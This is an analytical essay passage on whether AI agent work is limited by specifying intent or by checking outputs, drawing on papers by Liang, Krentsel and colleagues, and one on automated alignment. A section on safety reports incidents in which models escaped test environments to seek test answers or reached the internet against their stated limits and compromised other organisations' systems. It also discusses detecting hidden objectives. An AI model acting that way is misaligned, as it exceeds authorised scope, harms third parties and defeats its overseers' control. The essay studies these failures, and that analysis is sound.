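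If the novelty fraction were 0.3, the curator would have to specify six of her 20 decisions. In Liang's simulations, specifying a novel decision takes one unit of effort and checking any decision usually takes 0.05, so she would need six units to specify the six novel decisions and one to check all 20. Liang chose these values to illustrate the model, so they are not evidence about which limit matters more for real people.

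Liang argues that better checking cannot take the place of specification, because knowing whether an output is correct does not tell you what the correct output is. But one of the paper's own formulas complicates this. It gives the effort per decision as

*H*/*E* = ν(1 − 0.8*q*) + 0.05(1 − *q*) + 0.02

where *q* is the degree to which a computer can check the output. When ν is 0.3, raising *q* from 0 to 1 cuts the effort from 0.37 to 0.08, and most of the saving comes from the first term, which represents specification. The agent can keep trying until its work passes, so the person has less to explain. This works only if someone has already put a standard into the automatic check. For the last room, the curator has no standard from which anyone could write one.

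The novelty fraction counts the decisions the agent cannot predict, so it does not measure unformed intent either. The curator decided years ago that a twelve-year-old must be able to read the wall texts, but that rule is novel to an agent that knows nothing about the school visits. She has no view on how the exhibition should end, but the ending might be routine to an agent that has seen many exhibitions about vanished industries.

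The model assumes that people know what they want and tell the agent. Liang considers what follows if they don't. In exploratory work, intent arises along the way, so the person has to react to what the agent produces as well as give it instructions. Her effort then grows at least in proportion to the size of the task, which Liang takes to strengthen the paper's main conclusion. (An agent that pursued its own goals would not need her instructions at all, but Liang leaves that case outside the model.)

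In Liang's example, a founder gives an agent $10,000 and asks for an app that will bring in $100,000 a year. The request seems complete until the agent proposes an app that may be illegal, or one that will collapse in its sixth month. Liang counts each constraint the founder discovers this way as further specification.

But the founder also checks a proposal by reacting to it. When her intent forms during the work, the same ten minutes of reading can belong to both costs, and the model has no rule for dividing them. The two proposals may also reveal different kinds of gaps. If she rejects the app when she learns that it will collapse, she probably wanted a lasting business all along and was missing a fact. But she may not have decided yet whether she would accept some legal risk for that much income.

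Krentsel and colleagues instead distinguish the requirement gap, between the written requirements and what people want, from a *model gap*, between the conditions that developers assume when they test software and the conditions in which people use it. (The model here is a description of the software's environment, not a language model.) Both gaps contributed to the failure of the key-value store that regenerated values instead of storing them. The requirements didn't state that the store must keep what clients give it, which was a requirement gap, and the test used predictable values where real clients store arbitrary ones, which was a model gap. In the exhibition, there would be a model gap if a light meter gave a safe reading in December but the summer sun reached the drawings through a skylight.

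The model gap is only part of what makes evaluation difficult. Software can also break a written requirement under conditions its developers anticipated, yet pass its tests because they do not cover every case. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap, and a sound mathematical proof can close it.

They argue that, in general, no one can certify that either of the other gaps is closed. For the requirement gap, someone would have to show that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour people would accept in every relevant situation. People cannot write all of this down, because some of what they want is tacit and some they discover only by using the product. Covering every situation would also require a complete description of the world. A program that predicts people's judgments would not solve the problem, since it could match all their past judgments and still be wrong about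 the next. For the model gap, no one can establish from a list of conditions that the list is complete. Testing in the real world helps, but it cannot safely cover large disasters, and the world keeps changing.

There are exceptions when both the intent and the world are small enough. For example, an 8-bit adder is a circuit that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and keeps only the last eight binary digits of the result. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, each with one correct output, so developers can certify that both gaps are closed for the requirement that its outputs are correct. They would need new requirements and a new description of the environment to say anything about the circuit's power use.

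Part of this argument supports the objection, because it implies that people can't fully state what they want without a complete account of what could happen. But Krentsel and colleagues also note that narrowing one gap need not narrow the other. For the key-value store, the test values were unrealistic and the specification lacked a requirement, and fixing one of these problems would not have fixed the other.

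Certification is also stricter than an experiment needs. To compare the two limits, researchers only have to estimate how many of a curator's decisions change when she knows more, not prove that she knows everything. Neither paper attempts this estimate. Liang's simulation results follow from the model's assumptions, and Krentsel and colleagues apply their distinction to known failures without measuring how often each gap occurs.

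### Where the distinction matters for safety

Some safety failures involve almost no unformed intent. Krentsel and colleagues describe a breach in July 2026 in which an OpenAI model, looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity test, escaped the test environment, reached the internet and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also describe three incidents among 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. In these, Anthropic's Claude models had been told they had no internet access, but they reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and accessed the systems of three organisations.

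Krentsel and colleagues attribute these breaches partly to requirement gaps. No one had specified that solutions must come from inside the test environment, or that a model must stop if the environment contradicts its description. But the people running the tests did not need to work out whether they wanted models to break into other organisations. They would have refused at once if they had known what the agents would do. Almost everyone already agrees that an agent should not exceed its authorised scope, so fixed-answer studies are a good way to test methods for catching agents that do. Mock-ups and questions about goals would have done little to prevent the breaches. According to Krentsel and colleagues, blocking network access and keeping production credentials out of reach would have contained them.

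Judging open-ended alignment research is a mixed case. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which it defines as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". The definition combines missing criteria with flawed judgment, which the paper otherwise treats as separate properties. Recognising a bus in a photograph, for example, is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people know a bus when they see one even if they can't say exactly what makes it a bus.

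The bus example also shows that missing criteria do not always mean unformed intent, because people have a standard for buses and merely find it hard to articulate. Flawed judgment also implies that there is a right answer. A task could therefore fit the whole definition even if everyone involved had a settled standard.

The paper's main example is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Whether the agent has such an objective is a question of fact, and much of the difficulty is in weighing the evidence. In a hypothetical case from the paper, ten research papers all suggest the agent is safe but share an assumption that nobody has noticed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer starts at even odds and each paper doubles the odds that the agent is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds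 reach 1,024 to 1, and the chance of a hidden objective is about 0.1%. If the shared assumption means that all ten provide only as much evidence as one, the odds are 2 to 1, and the chance is 33%.

In the plan that the paper examines, developers deploy the new agent if the assessment is good enough, so somebody has to decide what counts as good enough. Suppose the reviewer would refuse any risk above 5% and accept any below 0.01%, but has no view about risks in between. If she believes the risk is 0.1%, she does not know what to do. If she then learns that it is really 33%, she refuses, and the gap in her standard does not matter. But if the true figure were 1%, even a perfect assessment would leave her undecided. Better evidence settles her decision only if it shows that the risk is outside the range where she has no standard.

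Other parts of the work have the same mixture. The paper lists steering a body of research as another hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because someone has to judge which directions are worth pursuing. That judgment depends partly on what research in each direction would find and partly on which risks the reviewer most wants to reduce. Many oversight methods break a hard judgment into easier ones, but the paper warns that some of the pieces will still require judgment. Breaking up the question might help the reviewer notice that the ten papers share an assumption, but she would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

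Researchers could try the full-information test here with AI models they have deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw, along with similar models that lack it. Reviewers would read research about one of these models and say whether they would release it, would refuse to, or are undecided. They would then learn whether the model has the flaw and what it would do if released. Undecided reviewers who could then decide had probably lacked knowledge, while those who still could not may have lacked a standard for deciding. This too is only a proposal, and it would work only for models that people understand well. It would not work for an agent more capable than any researcher, because nobody would know these facts about it.

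The curator could form her standard after the opening, but reviewers of alignment research may not have that chance. The paper argues that the field lacks safe feedback loops, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned AI before anyone caught the mistake. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that when nobody is available to settle an open question, developers should restrict an agent to actions they can undo. In many kinds of work, this would give people time to learn what they want. But johnswentworth points out that sharing information is irreversible, and that an AI that could share none would be of little use. For example, nobody could have taken back the plans for the fusion generator once the AI had shared them.
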